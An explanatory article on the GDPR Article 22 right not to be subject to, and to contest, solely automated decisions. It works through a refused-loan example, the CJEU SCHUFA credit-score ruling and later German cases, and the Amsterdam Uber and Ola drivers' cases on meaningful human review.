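# The GDPR right to contest automated decisions and its role in human control of AI systems

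## The right to contest in Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's general law on the processing of personal data. The EU adopted it in April 2016 as *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Article 22 restricts decisions that seriously affect people and are made by software without meaningful human involvement. In two of the three situations where it permits such decisions, it also lets the person affected contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

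The data subject is the person whose data an organisation processes. The controller is the organisation that determines why and how the processing happens, and it owes the duties in Article 22. In *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, the legal scholar Bygrave places the article among the GDPR provisions that aim to bring automated decision systems under greater human control. The 2016 wording remains in force in the EU, although the European Commission has proposed changes. The United Kingdom has replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* records.

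### A refused loan, paragraph by paragraph

Take a person who applies for a loan on a bank's website. Software combines the answers on the form with account records and data from a credit reference agency, calculates a score, compares the score with a cut-off and refuses the application. The refusal arrives within seconds, and nobody at the bank has looked at the file. EU lawmakers used this very case as an illustration in the preamble to the GDPR, and the Commission uses it again in its public guidance, *Are there restrictions on the use of automated decision-making?*

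Article 22 is titled *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*. Its first paragraph gives the data subject "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision produces legal effects for that person or "similarly significantly affects" them. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their reliability, health or economic situation. The loan score is a profile, and the refusal is a decision that follows from it.

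The bank's refusal probably has no legal effect, since applicants do not ordinarily have a legal right to a loan, but Article 22 can still apply if the refusal significantly affects the applicant. According to the European Commission, a decision has a legal effect if it affects someone's rights or legal status, such as the right to vote, and can have a significant effect by influencing their personal circumstances, behaviour or choices. The article does not cover trivial automated decisions.

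The word "solely" narrows the rule much further. If a loan officer had read the score, weighed it against other evidence and then decided, paragraph 1 would not apply, because it excludes systems that merely support a human decision. Courts have considered the harder questions of how much the officer must do and how paragraph 1 applies to a company that produces a score another company relies on.

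Paragraph 1 applies regardless of how sophisticated the software is. Bygrave observes that many automated systems in public administration use no machine learning, because they apply fixed statutory rules to calculate things like welfare payments. These systems can still take solely automated decisions. Bygrave considers profiling only one example of the processing the article covers. Some commentators hold that the decision must at least involve profiling, but Bygrave's reading better fits the phrase "including profiling".

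Paragraph 2 lifts the rule in three situations. The bank would most likely rely on the one for contracts, which applies when the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the data subject. Nišević, Sears and colleagues explain in *Understanding the legal bases for automated decision-making under the GDPR* that the controller must be able to show this necessity, and that it cannot do so if a less intrusive method would achieve the same goal effectively. A bank that could assess applications adequately with human staff would therefore have to explain why it needs automated decisions. They also criticise the words "entering into", because they seem to let a controller make automated decisions about a person with whom it has no contract yet. The refused applicant is in that position, and may never get a contract.

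EU or member state law can also authorise the decision. Recital 71, in the preamble, mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a possible purpose. Policing and national security mostly fall under separate legal frameworks, so Article 22 does not govern a police force's predictive software.

The remaining exception is explicit consent. The GDPR does not define "explicit", but regulators take it to require an express statement, such as a signed document or a completed electronic form, and the controller has to prove that it obtained one. Consent must also be free, and Nišević and colleagues argue that it is not free if refusing puts the person at a disadvantage. On that strict view, a bank that tells applicants to accept automated scoring or borrow elsewhere has no valid consent. It would need to offer a human assessment on comparable terms before it could safely rely on this exception.

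Article 22(3) contains the right to contest. A controller that relies on contract or explicit consent must take suitable measures to protect the data subject, including "at least" the rights to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. For example, an applicant refused by a bank could ask for an employee to open the file (human intervention), tell the employee that the arrears on record belong to a former flatmate (expressing a point of view) and ask the bank to withdraw the refusal (contesting the decision).

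The right to contest a refusal does not entitle the applicant to the loan, since the bank may review the file properly and refuse again. Bygrave interprets the right to contest as a right of review and argues that a fair review must include reasons. Article 22 does not specify the procedure, including how the bank employee should weigh the applicant's evidence and whether the refusal stands during the review.

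Paragraph 3 covers the contract and consent exceptions but not the exception for decisions authorised by statute. If a tax office's software withholds a refund under such a statute, the taxpayer cannot rely on paragraph 3 to contest the result. The taxpayer must look instead to the statute itself, which paragraph 2(b) requires to lay down suitable safeguards. Nišević and colleagues report that the Dutch law implementing the GDPR, for example, leaves it to the legislator to decide on automated decision-making in the public sector and to provide safeguards where the state uses it. A statute may well have to include a right of review, because human rights law and administrative law often require one when the state exercises authority over citizens, as Bygrave points out, but the content of that right can differ from one statute to the next.

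Official summaries tend to obscure the difference in safeguards between Article 22's three exceptions. In *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, the Irish Data Protection Commission lists the exceptions together and adds that the safeguards "may include" human intervention. That wording is fair when a statute authorises the decision, but too weak for a bank relying on contract or consent, which must offer human intervention as a minimum.

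Paragraph 4 restricts the use of the especially sensitive data listed in Article 9 of the GDPR, which includes data on health, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation and trade union membership. Even when one of the exceptions allows an automated decision, the controller may base it on such data only with the data subject's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest under law, and must have suitable safeguards in either case. If the bank's software drew on the applicant's medical history, the contract exception alone would not be enough. Nišević and colleagues note that the list omits gender, age, financial situation and location, although any of them can be a basis for discrimination. Paragraph 4 therefore does not apply to a credit model merely because it marks people down for their postcode.

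### Recital 71 and the duty to inform

The GDPR's articles lay down rules, and the recitals that precede them state the reasons for those rules. Courts use the recitals to interpret the articles and identify their purpose, but a recital does not create an obligation on its own, as Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) point out in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*.

Recital 71 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) accompanies Article 22 and gives as examples the refusal of an online credit application and "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention". In places it goes further than the article. It says that solely automated decisions with serious effects should not concern a child, whereas Article 22 does not distinguish between children and adults. It also says that controllers should use appropriate statistical procedures, reduce the risk of error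 and prevent discriminatory effects.

For someone who wants to contest a decision, the most important addition is the right to obtain "an explanation of the decision reached". Paragraph 3 lists the other safeguards but omits this one, and scholars have long argued over the omission. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi maintained in 2017 that the GDPR therefore contains no enforceable right to have an individual decision explained afterwards. Nišević and colleagues likewise treat the explanation as not legally required. Bygrave argues instead that the right follows from several binding provisions together: the duties to inform, the right to contest, and the general requirement to process data fairly and transparently. Bygrave's point about contesting is persuasive in practice, because an applicant who knows only that a bank turned them down can hardly tell the bank what it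 got wrong.

Articles 13 to 15 contain the binding duties to inform, which apply at different times. Article 13 applies when the bank collects data directly from the applicant through the online form. Article 14 covers data from another source, here the credit reference agency. Article 15 lets the applicant request information, including after the refusal. For a solely automated decision with serious effects, all three require the controller to disclose that such decision-making exists, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the significance and expected consequences for the data subject.

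Article 12 adds that the information must be concise, intelligible and in plain language, so the bank could not meet its duty by handing over source code or a page of equations. Bygrave considers this stricter than transparency alone, since a controller can use disclosure to confuse people. Under Recital 63, access to information should not harm trade secrets, but this should not lead the controller to refuse all information. The text does not make clear how specific the bank must be, and in particular whether "the logic involved" means how the scoring system works in general or why this application failed.

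### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

Worries about automated judgment entered data protection law long before the GDPR, in a French act on computing and civil liberties dated 6 January 1978. The bill had passed through the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, seven weeks earlier. The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique et aux libertés* (1977) opened with the principle that computing must serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, private life or liberties. Its second article began by prohibiting judicial decisions involving an assessment of human conduct from being based on automated processing that profiled the person.

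France later pressed for a similar rule at the European level, which became Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive. It required member states to grant everyone the right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated data processing intended to evaluate personal aspects such as performance at work, creditworthiness, reliability or conduct. The rule now extended well beyond court decisions, and a refused loan applicant could benefit from it once national law had put it into effect.

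The Commission had explained its thinking in 1992, in a passage that Thouvenin and colleagues quote. It feared that the output of increasingly sophisticated software would have "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that human decision-makers would give it too much weight and thereby abdicate their responsibilities. This concern applies fully to a loan officer who approves whatever the screen suggests, yet the rule that emerged covers only decisions in which no officer is involved or the officer's involvement is not real.

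A directive leaves member states to write its aims into their own law, and they implemented Article 15 of the 1995 directive in quite different ways. Austria, Belgium, Germany and Finland prohibited the decisions it covered, the United Kingdom gave people a right to object, and Italy combined the two approaches. The rest of the directive was also implemented unevenly. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, the legislators gave this as a reason for the new law, because such differences could obstruct business across the EU and distort competition. Unlike a directive, a regulation applies directly in every member state.

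Article 22 kept the core of Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive but made several changes. On Bygrave's preferred reading, it no longer requires an evaluation of personal aspects, so it covers more kinds of decision. It added an exception for explicit consent, which made automated decisions easier to justify, and a special limit on the use of sensitive data. The right to contest is also new. The Directive mentioned only arrangements that let people put their point of view, as an example of a suitable safeguard for decisions connected with a contract. A controller could satisfy that by receiving a letter, whereas the GDPR requires it to provide human intervention and a way to challenge the result.

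The drafting history otherwise offers little guidance. The Commission first proposed a rule on "measures based on profiling", which the European Parliament turned into a right to object to profiling. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, then brought the rule back to automated decisions. Thouvenin and colleagues find it hard to say what the lawmakers intended, and blame poor drafting for the dispute that followed.

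### Prohibition or right

Article 22(1) gives the data subject a "right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision, and the meaning of this phrase is disputed. On one reading, controllers may not take such decisions unless an exception applies. On the other, they may take them until the data subject invokes the right.

Suppose that the bank cannot show necessity, has no consent and has no statute authorising the decision. If paragraph 1 is a prohibition, the refusal was unlawful as soon as the software issued it, and the bank risks a fine whether or not the applicant complained or suffered any harm. If it is a right, the bank may run its system as long as it can switch to a human decision for any applicant who asks. The practical difference is large because many people will never ask. Some will not know that software made the decision, and others will assume that complaining is pointless.

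The Article 29 Working Party, then the coordinating body for data protection regulators, interpreted Article 22 as a prohibition on automated decision-making in draft guidelines in 2017. Meyer reported in *Did the WP29 misinterpret the GDPR on automated decision-making?* that this interpretation surprised privacy lawyers, who did not find it in the text. It has nonetheless become the majority view among scholars. An Austrian court and two Dutch courts also adopted it without explaining their reasoning.

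The best argument for prohibition comes from the consent exception. If paragraph 1 merely gave people a right to refuse automated decisions, anyone content with such a decision could choose not to exercise the right, and an exception based on consent would be unnecessary. The exception makes sense only if the controller may not make these decisions by default. Thouvenin and colleagues, who reach the opposite conclusion, concede that this argument is powerful.

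Those who read Article 22 as a prohibition also cite the EU's sister law on data processing by police and criminal justice authorities, which expressly prohibits comparable decisions unless a law authorises them. But the comparison could also count against their reading, because the EU adopted both texts on the same day and the drafters may have meant different things when they wrote "prohibited" in one and "right" in the other.

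The wording of Article 22(1) supports reading it as a right that people must invoke rather than as a prohibition. The French, German, Italian and Spanish versions also speak of a right, and the article sits in the chapter on the rights of the data subject. The duties to inform provide a stronger argument. Articles 13 and 14 oblige controllers to tell people about automated decision-making "referred to in Article 22(1) and (4)". If paragraph 1 confers a right, this information lets people know that they have something to refuse, but if it is a prohibition, the GDPR requires controllers to announce something they may not do.

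Defenders of prohibition reply that the duties apply when an exception makes the decision lawful. Thouvenin and colleagues object that the articles would then have referred to paragraph 2, which contains the exceptions. This objection seems weaker than the argument it defends. Paragraph 1 describes the decisions in question, so a drafter would naturally cite it to identify them, whatever its legal effect. Defenders of prohibition have more difficulty explaining the consent exception.

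Thouvenin and colleagues also argue that a right respects human dignity better than a ban, because it lets people choose between a human and a machine, and that the old assumption that machines make worse decisions no longer holds in general. They cite the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, which prohibited a few practices, set conditions for high-risk systems and otherwise generally permitted the use of AI. These arguments settle little, because an applicant who does not know about a choice gains little from it, and a proposal from 2021 is slight evidence of what lawmakers meant in 2016. Bygrave also favours a right, but because of the wording, the legislative history and the fit with other provisions. The question eventually reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, in a case about credit scores.

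When the bank relies on contract or consent, the right to contest in paragraph 3 applies in the same way on either reading. The readings differ when no exception is available. A right to be invoked would then give the applicant a human decision on request, similar to human intervention under paragraph 3, while a prohibition would mean that the software should never have made the decision.

### Deciding, supervising and reviewing

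People can control an automated system in several ways, and Article 22 concerns some more than others. They can make the decision themselves, using the software's output as one piece of evidence. They can supervise the system and step in or shut it down when something goes wrong. They can also review a particular decision after someone has challenged it.

At the bank, a loan officer who reads the file and makes up their own mind is deciding. This requires meaningful human involvement, which means the officer needs the authority, competence and information to change the outcome before it takes effect. A risk manager who checks each week whether the model's error rate has risen is supervising. An employee who reopens a refused application because the applicant complained is reviewing. One employee could do all three jobs, but each requires different information. The risk manager needs statistics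 about thousands of applications and may never see the applicant's name, whereas the reviewer needs this applicant's file and an explanation of why the software rejected the application.

Article 22 concerns human involvement in making and reviewing individual decisions. Paragraph 1 applies only when no person has meaningfully taken part in the decision, and paragraph 3 provides for review. Article 22 does not mention supervision of the system as a whole, and such supervision does not exempt a decision from it. If software alone refuses an applicant, the article still applies even if a risk manager monitors the system's error rate.

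The same holds for the human work of building and running the system. Nišević and colleagues point out that people always play a part in automated decision-making. They delegate the decision to a machine, feed it data, and may interpret the result. Thouvenin and colleagues stress that machines follow rules that humans have set or at least approved. If all of this counted as human involvement, hardly any decision would be solely automated, and Article 22 would almost never apply. Human involvement therefore has to mean involvement in the decision about the individual.

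Other provisions of EU law cover supervision. The GDPR requires an impact assessment before a controller begins systematic and extensive evaluations of people that lead to serious decisions, even if those decisions are not fully automated. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Both duties apply without a complaint, whereas review under Article 22(3) normally starts with one, after the decision has taken effect. A bank that corrects a mistake about a flatmate's arrears in one applicant's file has complied with that applicant's request, and Article 22(3) does not expressly oblige it to look for the same mistake in other files.

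## When a decision counts as automated, in the SCHUFA credit score case

The bank in the loan example calculated its own score. Many lenders instead buy one from a credit agency, so two organisations contribute to the refusal. In Case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide whether the agency, too, makes an automated decision. The case was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22 (*To Score Is to Decide*, Verfassungsblog, 2023).

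### One company's score and another's refusal

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned credit scoring by SCHUFA, a private German company that sells businesses information about people's creditworthiness. SCHUFA predicts whether someone will repay a loan by assigning them to a group of people with comparable characteristics and assuming that they will behave as the group did. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and to erase some entries that she considered wrong.

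SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined how it calculates scores. It would not disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020 and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, so the defendant is the state, not SCHUFA or the lender. The Wiesbaden court asked the CJEU whether the automated calculation of a score is already a decision under Article 22(1) if a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA objected that it had given OQ enough information and had since erased the score. Despite this objection, the CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023 that calculating the score is a decision in those circumstances.

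### The three conditions

The CJEU split Article 22(1) into three conditions (a decision, solely automated processing, and a legal or similarly significant effect) and examined each in turn.

The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court read the word broadly because Article 22(1) covers acts that have no legal effect but significantly affect someone, and because Recital 71 says a decision "may include a measure". On this reading, a number estimating how likely someone is to repay can be a decision. This is broader than the ordinary meaning of the word, since the number does not itself grant or refuse anything.

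The Court addressed the "solely automated" condition in one paragraph. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court's question described an automated calculation. For this condition, the Court therefore looked for human involvement only in the making of the score. A loan officer who reads the score before refusing the loan does not make the score any less automated. The officer's work matters only for the remaining condition, which concerns effects.

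A credit score affects people only when someone uses it, so the CJEU looked at what lenders do with it. The Wiesbaden court had found that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". The CJEU concluded that such a score at the very least affects the applicant significantly, and that calculating it is itself a decision.

On how much the lender must rely on the score, the judgment says both that the lender must draw "strongly" on it and that it must play "a determining role". The second phrase is probably the better guide. The language of the case was German, and the VwGH (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, takes from the judgment the words "maßgeblich geleitet", roughly "decisively guided". Under that wording, it is not enough for the lender to find the score useful.

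### The gap in protection

The CJEU had a practical reason for this broad reading. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not be making one, and OQ could not use Article 15 to obtain the logic behind her score from SCHUFA. The lender might owe her that information, but lenders generally do not have it. Blasek (2025) diagrams the resulting circle, in which the bank cites the score but cannot explain it, and the agency gives only general information because it has supposedly decided nothing.

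The Court also saw a risk that banks could circumvent Article 22. A bank that scores applicants with its own software has to comply with the article. If it could buy the same score from another company and treat the purchase as mere preparation, Article 22 would not apply to the most important step, even though the applicant would be no better off.

### A prohibition in principle

The judgment also settled the dispute over how to read Article 22(1). The CJEU held that it lays down "a prohibition in principle", which can be breached even if the data subject does not object. In its brief reasoning, the Court followed the Advocate General, who advises it before it rules, and added that paragraph 2 authorises solely automated decisions in only three cases. It did not discuss whether the duties to inform support the opposite reading, as Thouvenin and colleagues had argued. National courts must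 nevertheless follow its interpretation.

Under the SCHUFA ruling, a credit agency's score is unlawful if lenders draw strongly on it, unless an exception applies. Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that credit agencies, not just lenders, must now comply with Article 22.

None of the exceptions clearly covers a credit agency. The applicant wants a contract with the bank, not with SCHUFA. Since the exception for contracts refers to "a data controller", an agency could argue that the bank's contract is enough, but it would still have to show that its automated score is necessary for that contract. Explicit consent may not be freely given, just as when a bank insists on it. The remaining exception is authorisation by statute.

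The Wiesbaden court doubted that Germany's statute on scoring, § 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, was adequate, because it regulated the use of scores but not their calculation. The CJEU left that court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception, as the National Law Review reported.

Drawing on Recital 71, the CJEU held that such a statute must provide at least the three rights that Article 22(3) guarantees for decisions based on contract or consent. This considerably narrows the difference between the exceptions. The taxpayer whose refund was withheld still depends on the statute for a right to contest the decision, but the statute must now provide one.

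### Contesting the score and the refusal

If the score and the refusal are separate decisions, the applicant may have to contest both. The agency and the bank control different parts of the process, so neither can correct every possible error.

| Problem | What the agency can do | What the bank can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agency's file contains a former flatmate's debt | Correct the file and calculate a new score | Disregard the score, but not correct the agency's file |
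| The application form states the wrong income | Nothing, if it does not hold income data | Correct the form and decide again |
| The agency's formula gives one late payment too much weight | Reassess the score or change the formula | Give the score less weight |
| The bank's cut-off is too strict for this applicant | Nothing | Make an exception or lower the cut-off |

Resolving the problem with one firm does not resolve it with the other. If SCHUFA removes the flatmate's debt, Article 19 of the GDPR generally requires it to inform those who received the wrong data. The Article does not require the bank to reopen the application, so the applicant has to ask the bank to do so. If the bank makes an exception but the debt stays on SCHUFA's file, the next lender or landlord will receive the same bad score.

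Article 22 may also give the applicant no right to contest the refusal. The CJEU left open whether the lender's refusal is an automated decision. The refusal is automated if the bank's software issued it, but not if an employee really weighed the case, and then the score was probably not decisive either. In that case, the applicant has only the ordinary rights to see personal data and have errors corrected. These rights help if the score wrongly included the flatmate's debt, but not if the data is correct and the formula is harsh.

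### How strongly is "strongly"?

Whether a SCHUFA score counts as an automated decision depends on how the bank uses it. If a bank refuses practically everyone below a fixed cut-off, as in the facts on which the CJEU ruled, the score is itself the decision. Another bank might buy the same score for the same applicant but have a clerk read it alongside payslips, rent, existing debts and years of account history. If the clerk lends to many people with poor scores and turns down others with good ones, the bank does not draw strongly on the score. SCHUFA has then made no decision about the applicant, even though it did the same calculation for both banks.

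If a bank automatically refuses every applicant below a cut-off and passes the rest to a clerk, the score decides the outcome for the first group but may be one factor among many for the second. The test therefore works better if a court applies it to the individual refusal than to the bank's business as a whole.

A harder case arises when a bank's software feeds the agency's score into its own model with twenty other items and then refuses the loan without any clerk's involvement. The bank has clearly made a solely automated decision, and the applicant can contest it with the bank. But the agency's score may not have been decisive. If it wasn't, the applicant cannot use Article 15 to demand the score's logic from the agency, and the bank still does not know that logic, so part of the gap that worried the Court remains.

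The legal guide *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* treats a high rate of agreement between staff and software as an indication that decisions are automated, but not as proof, because staff may have reviewed each case and agreed. The guide also reports that credit agencies now require their customers by contract not to rely decisively on the score. If a bank still refuses nearly everyone with a low score, this clause should not help the agency, because the CJEU's test concerns what the lender actually does. In cases brought by drivers, Dutch courts examined how much a human reviewer must do.

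### Does the ruling reach too far?

Critics of the judgment complain that the Court never defined "determining". They also object that whether a score is a prohibited decision depends on what the scoring company's customer does with it. The company does not control that, yet it may have to know the answer before it calculates the score. The same reasoning could apply to firms that rank job applicants, screen tenants or flag suspicious payments, if their customers usually follow the result.

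On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner said that organisations often use AI systems to prepare decisions, much as lenders use credit agencies, according to DataGuidance. The commissioner added that the systems' suggestions could themselves count as decisions if they play a significant role. "Significant" is a looser standard than "determining", and the objection would be stronger if regulators adopted it.

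The best reply is that the scoring company holds the information. It chose the factors and weights, and an applicant who can turn only to the bank will learn little about them. The test also excludes scores that customers genuinely weigh against other evidence and scores with trivial consequences, and a company it covers may continue if it meets the conditions of an exception. An agency that sells scores to banks for lending decisions should expect the banks to rely on them. The reply is less convincing for a supplier of general-purpose software, which may not know that one customer has started rejecting people based on its output.

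### How courts applied the test

The CJEU relied on a finding about what banks generally do, but individual claimants then had to prove what happened in their own case, usually without access to the lender's files. German courts disagreed about how much claimants had to show.

A regional court set the easiest standard for claimants in April 2025. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the LG Bayreuth presumed that a business that pays for an agency's service lets the score decisively influence its decision, unless the agency proves otherwise. This presumption is generous, since the second bank in the example above also pays for its scores.

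OLG München (2025), a higher regional court, was stricter and required a claimant who wanted to stop SCHUFA's automated scoring to show that a particular business had based a particular decision at least decisively on the score. In the court's view, Article 22 does not protect anyone from the mere calculation of a probability.

In January 2026 another higher regional court, the OLG Bamberg, went further. The headnotes to its *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) limit the claim to automated decisions that have a direct legal effect without a third party stepping in on its own responsibility. This is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's judgment. The score in that case reached the applicant through a third party, and the CJEU accepted a significant effect as sufficient.

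Several people sued SCHUFA for an explanation of their scores. SCHUFA had already sent them the scores it had passed on in the previous twelve months, with rating levels, probabilities of payment and the types of data used, but they wanted to know how the figures were calculated (Schebitz 2026, *SCHUFA-Auskunft*). A higher regional court in Dresden ruled largely in their favour. On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, partly overturned the Dresden court's four judgments and sent the cases back, so SCHUFA does not have to provide anything more for now (Hesse 2026, *SCHUFA vor Gericht*).

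Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, explains that under the ruling, people can demand a deeper explanation of how a score was calculated only once it has had a noticeable consequence for a contract. But if SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows promptly, the court presumes that the score caused the refusal. The claimant no longer needs the bank's internal papers, which removes much of the difficulty that the Munich court's standard had created.

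Hubrig welcomes the presumption but objects that the BGH has turned the right of access into merely a way to limit damage after a decision. This criticism matters for someone who wants to check a score before looking for a flat, but less for the right to contest, which a person uses after a decision. The Austrian case before the VwGH involved a similar dispute, in which the company complained that it should not have to explain its scoring unless the request concerned a specific decision.

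### Germany's new scoring law

SCHUFA has been replacing the scores at issue in these cases since spring 2026. The older industry scores used more than 250 criteria, according to Blasek, while the new score uses twelve, according to Hubrig. Having fewer criteria makes mistakes easier for people to spot, but it does not change the legal test, because a bank can draw just as strongly on a simple score as on a complicated one.

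The Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026) also changed the law, replacing § 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act with a new § 37a on 20 November 2026. The new section permits companies both to create and to use scores, which addresses the Wiesbaden court's main doubt. But it prohibits the use of certain data, including sensitive data, age, sex, name, social media data, payments into and out of bank accounts, and addresses. Under the old law an agency could use an address as long as it used other data too, whereas a score that relies on § 37a cannot use an address at all, including the postcode.

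On request, the creator of a score must also disclose the data and criteria used, the weight of the most influential ones, how meaningful the score is and who received it. It must keep the necessary information for a year.

Industry groups opposed the restrictions. The digital trade association Bitkom (2026) argued that the draft failed to create legal certainty and criticised its absolute ban on address data. The credit agency CRIF had already called an earlier draft partly contrary to EU law. The CJEU's judgment gives CRIF's argument some support, because it bars member states from adding their own rules on when a company's legitimate interests justify processing and from fixing the balance of interests in advance. The government's majority in parliament can answer that Article 22 requires such a statute to contain suitable safeguards, and that Recital 71 mentions preventing discrimination.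 The CJEU may have to decide which view is right.

Section 37a also gives people the right to contest a decision based on a score, to state their view and to obtain a decision by a natural person. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) explains that these rights apply against each company only for the decisions it takes itself, so the applicant with two complaints still has to make both.

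The committee expected about 20,000 challenges a year, an estimate it called very rough. It assumed that 5% of eight million enquiries would produce a result that is not positive, and that 5% of the people concerned would contest it. It allowed 15 minutes of staff time for each challenge, at a total cost of €170,000 a year. The 15 minutes are a costing assumption that does not bind anyone, but they have to cover retrieving the data and drafting a reply, which leaves an employee little time to reconsider the decision.

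## When human involvement is real, in the Uber and Ola drivers' cases

In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU did not have to decide how much a human reviewer must do. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola took that question to the courts in Amsterdam. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for fraud, and it said employees had reviewed each case first. If those reviews were real, the closures were human decisions, and the drivers could not use Article 22 to contest them.

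A group of UK drivers and one Portuguese driver brought three cases, two against Uber and one against Ola. James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam, who had also beaten Uber in the UK Supreme Court, led the action (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021). The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) supported it. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. The district court ruled on all three cases on 11 March 2021, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 4 April 2023.

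### Two reviewers and a fraud alert

Uber's software searched for possible fraud and alerted the company's risk team for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Uber closed an account only if two employees of that team agreed, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first judgment. Four drivers lost their accounts in this way. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber notified them that they had broken its terms by committing fraud, but nobody contacted them personally, and they lost a large part of their income.

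The district court accepted this as meaningful human intervention. It therefore rejected the claim that Uber had made solely automated decisions, according to the Dutch law firm De Clercq. The procedure looks demanding on paper, since either employee could have prevented the closure by disagreeing.

On appeal, Uber again relied on its two reviewers and its internal protocols (BDK Advokati, *Uber judgment*). This time the court wanted evidence of what the reviewers had done, and it found that Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of the four drivers. Uber had not heard the drivers or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*). It also gave no examples of drivers whom the risk team had contacted. According to Eurofound's summary, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal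 rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), the reviews were no more than a symbolic act.

The two courts seem to have disagreed more about proof than about the law. Both asked whether the human intervention was meaningful, but the district court accepted a description of the procedure, while the appeal court expected Uber to show that the procedure worked. The appeal court's approach is fairer to drivers because Uber has the records of each review, whereas a driver cannot know how long the reviewer spent on the file.

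Having two reviewers does not help much if both see only the data the software used. If the software flags a driver for taking a long route to inflate the fare, two employees looking at the same map will probably agree that the driver took a detour, but they will not know that the police had closed the road unless the driver tells them.

Another group of drivers won a stronger order in early 2021. The court classified Uber's decisions to dismiss them as solely automated, ordered Uber to restore their accounts within a week and awarded €3,536.89, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). But this was a default judgment because Uber had not defended the case, so the court did not test Uber's account of human review.

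### Fares, rides and driver profiles

Staff played no part in the individual results of the other disputed systems. The courts instead had to decide whether those results counted as decisions and whether they affected drivers seriously enough.

| System | What the software did | District court, 2021 | Court of appeal, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ola's fare deductions | Took money off a driver's earnings for rides it classed as invalid | A solely automated decision under Article 22 | The appeal turned on Ola's other systems |
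| Uber's ride allocation | Grouped nearby drivers and passengers and chose the best matches | Automated, but with no significant effect | A decision under Article 22 |
| Ola's driver profiles | Calculated a fraud probability score and an earnings profile | Profiling, but not a decision under Article 22 | Covered by Article 22 |

The fare deductions were the easiest case because Ola's software reduced a driver's pay without an employee looking at the ride first. The district court ordered Ola to explain the logic of these decisions. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) note that no Dutch court had previously recognised a right to such an explanation.

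Ride allocation is harder to judge. Missing one ride costs a driver a few euros, so the district court's view makes sense for a single match. But the software makes these matches all day, and together they largely determine what a driver earns. The appeal court's view accounts for this combined effect better. The court also treated Uber's automatic calculation of fares as a decision under Article 22.

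Ride allocations are harder to reverse than account closures. Uber can reopen an account after a successful challenge, but it cannot give back a ride that another driver has already taken. A driver who wants to contest ride allocation will usually have to challenge the criteria, such as the weight the software gives to past cancellations, and the company can change those only for many drivers at once.

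Ola's fraud score raised the same question as SCHUFA's credit score, which was whether calculating a probability can itself be an automated decision under Article 22. A probability of fraud does not by itself suspend drivers or reduce their pay, which explains why the district court treated the score only as profiling. The appeal court read Article 22 more broadly, eight months before the CJEU did the same for credit scores.

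### The regulators' test

Both courts could draw on non-binding guidelines, known as WP251, that the EU's data protection regulators adopted in October 2017 and revised in February 2018. Under them, human involvement counts only if it is meaningful and more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

Companies therefore cannot avoid Article 22 by having someone rubber-stamp the software's results, as *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022) points out. The paper reviewed more than 70 European cases and regulatory documents and found that courts and regulators look at the whole organisation around a decision, including its structure, reporting lines and staff training. It also found that courts had often accepted quite limited human involvement. The Amsterdam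 district court's judgment fits that pattern, but the appeal judgment departs from it.

Uber's risk team had formal authority, because an account stayed open unless both reviewers agreed to close it. Formal authority gives reviewers little real control if they must justify themselves to a manager every time they disagree with the software but never when they agree. Uber could have strengthened its case with a log showing how many alerts its reviewers had dismissed, and why.

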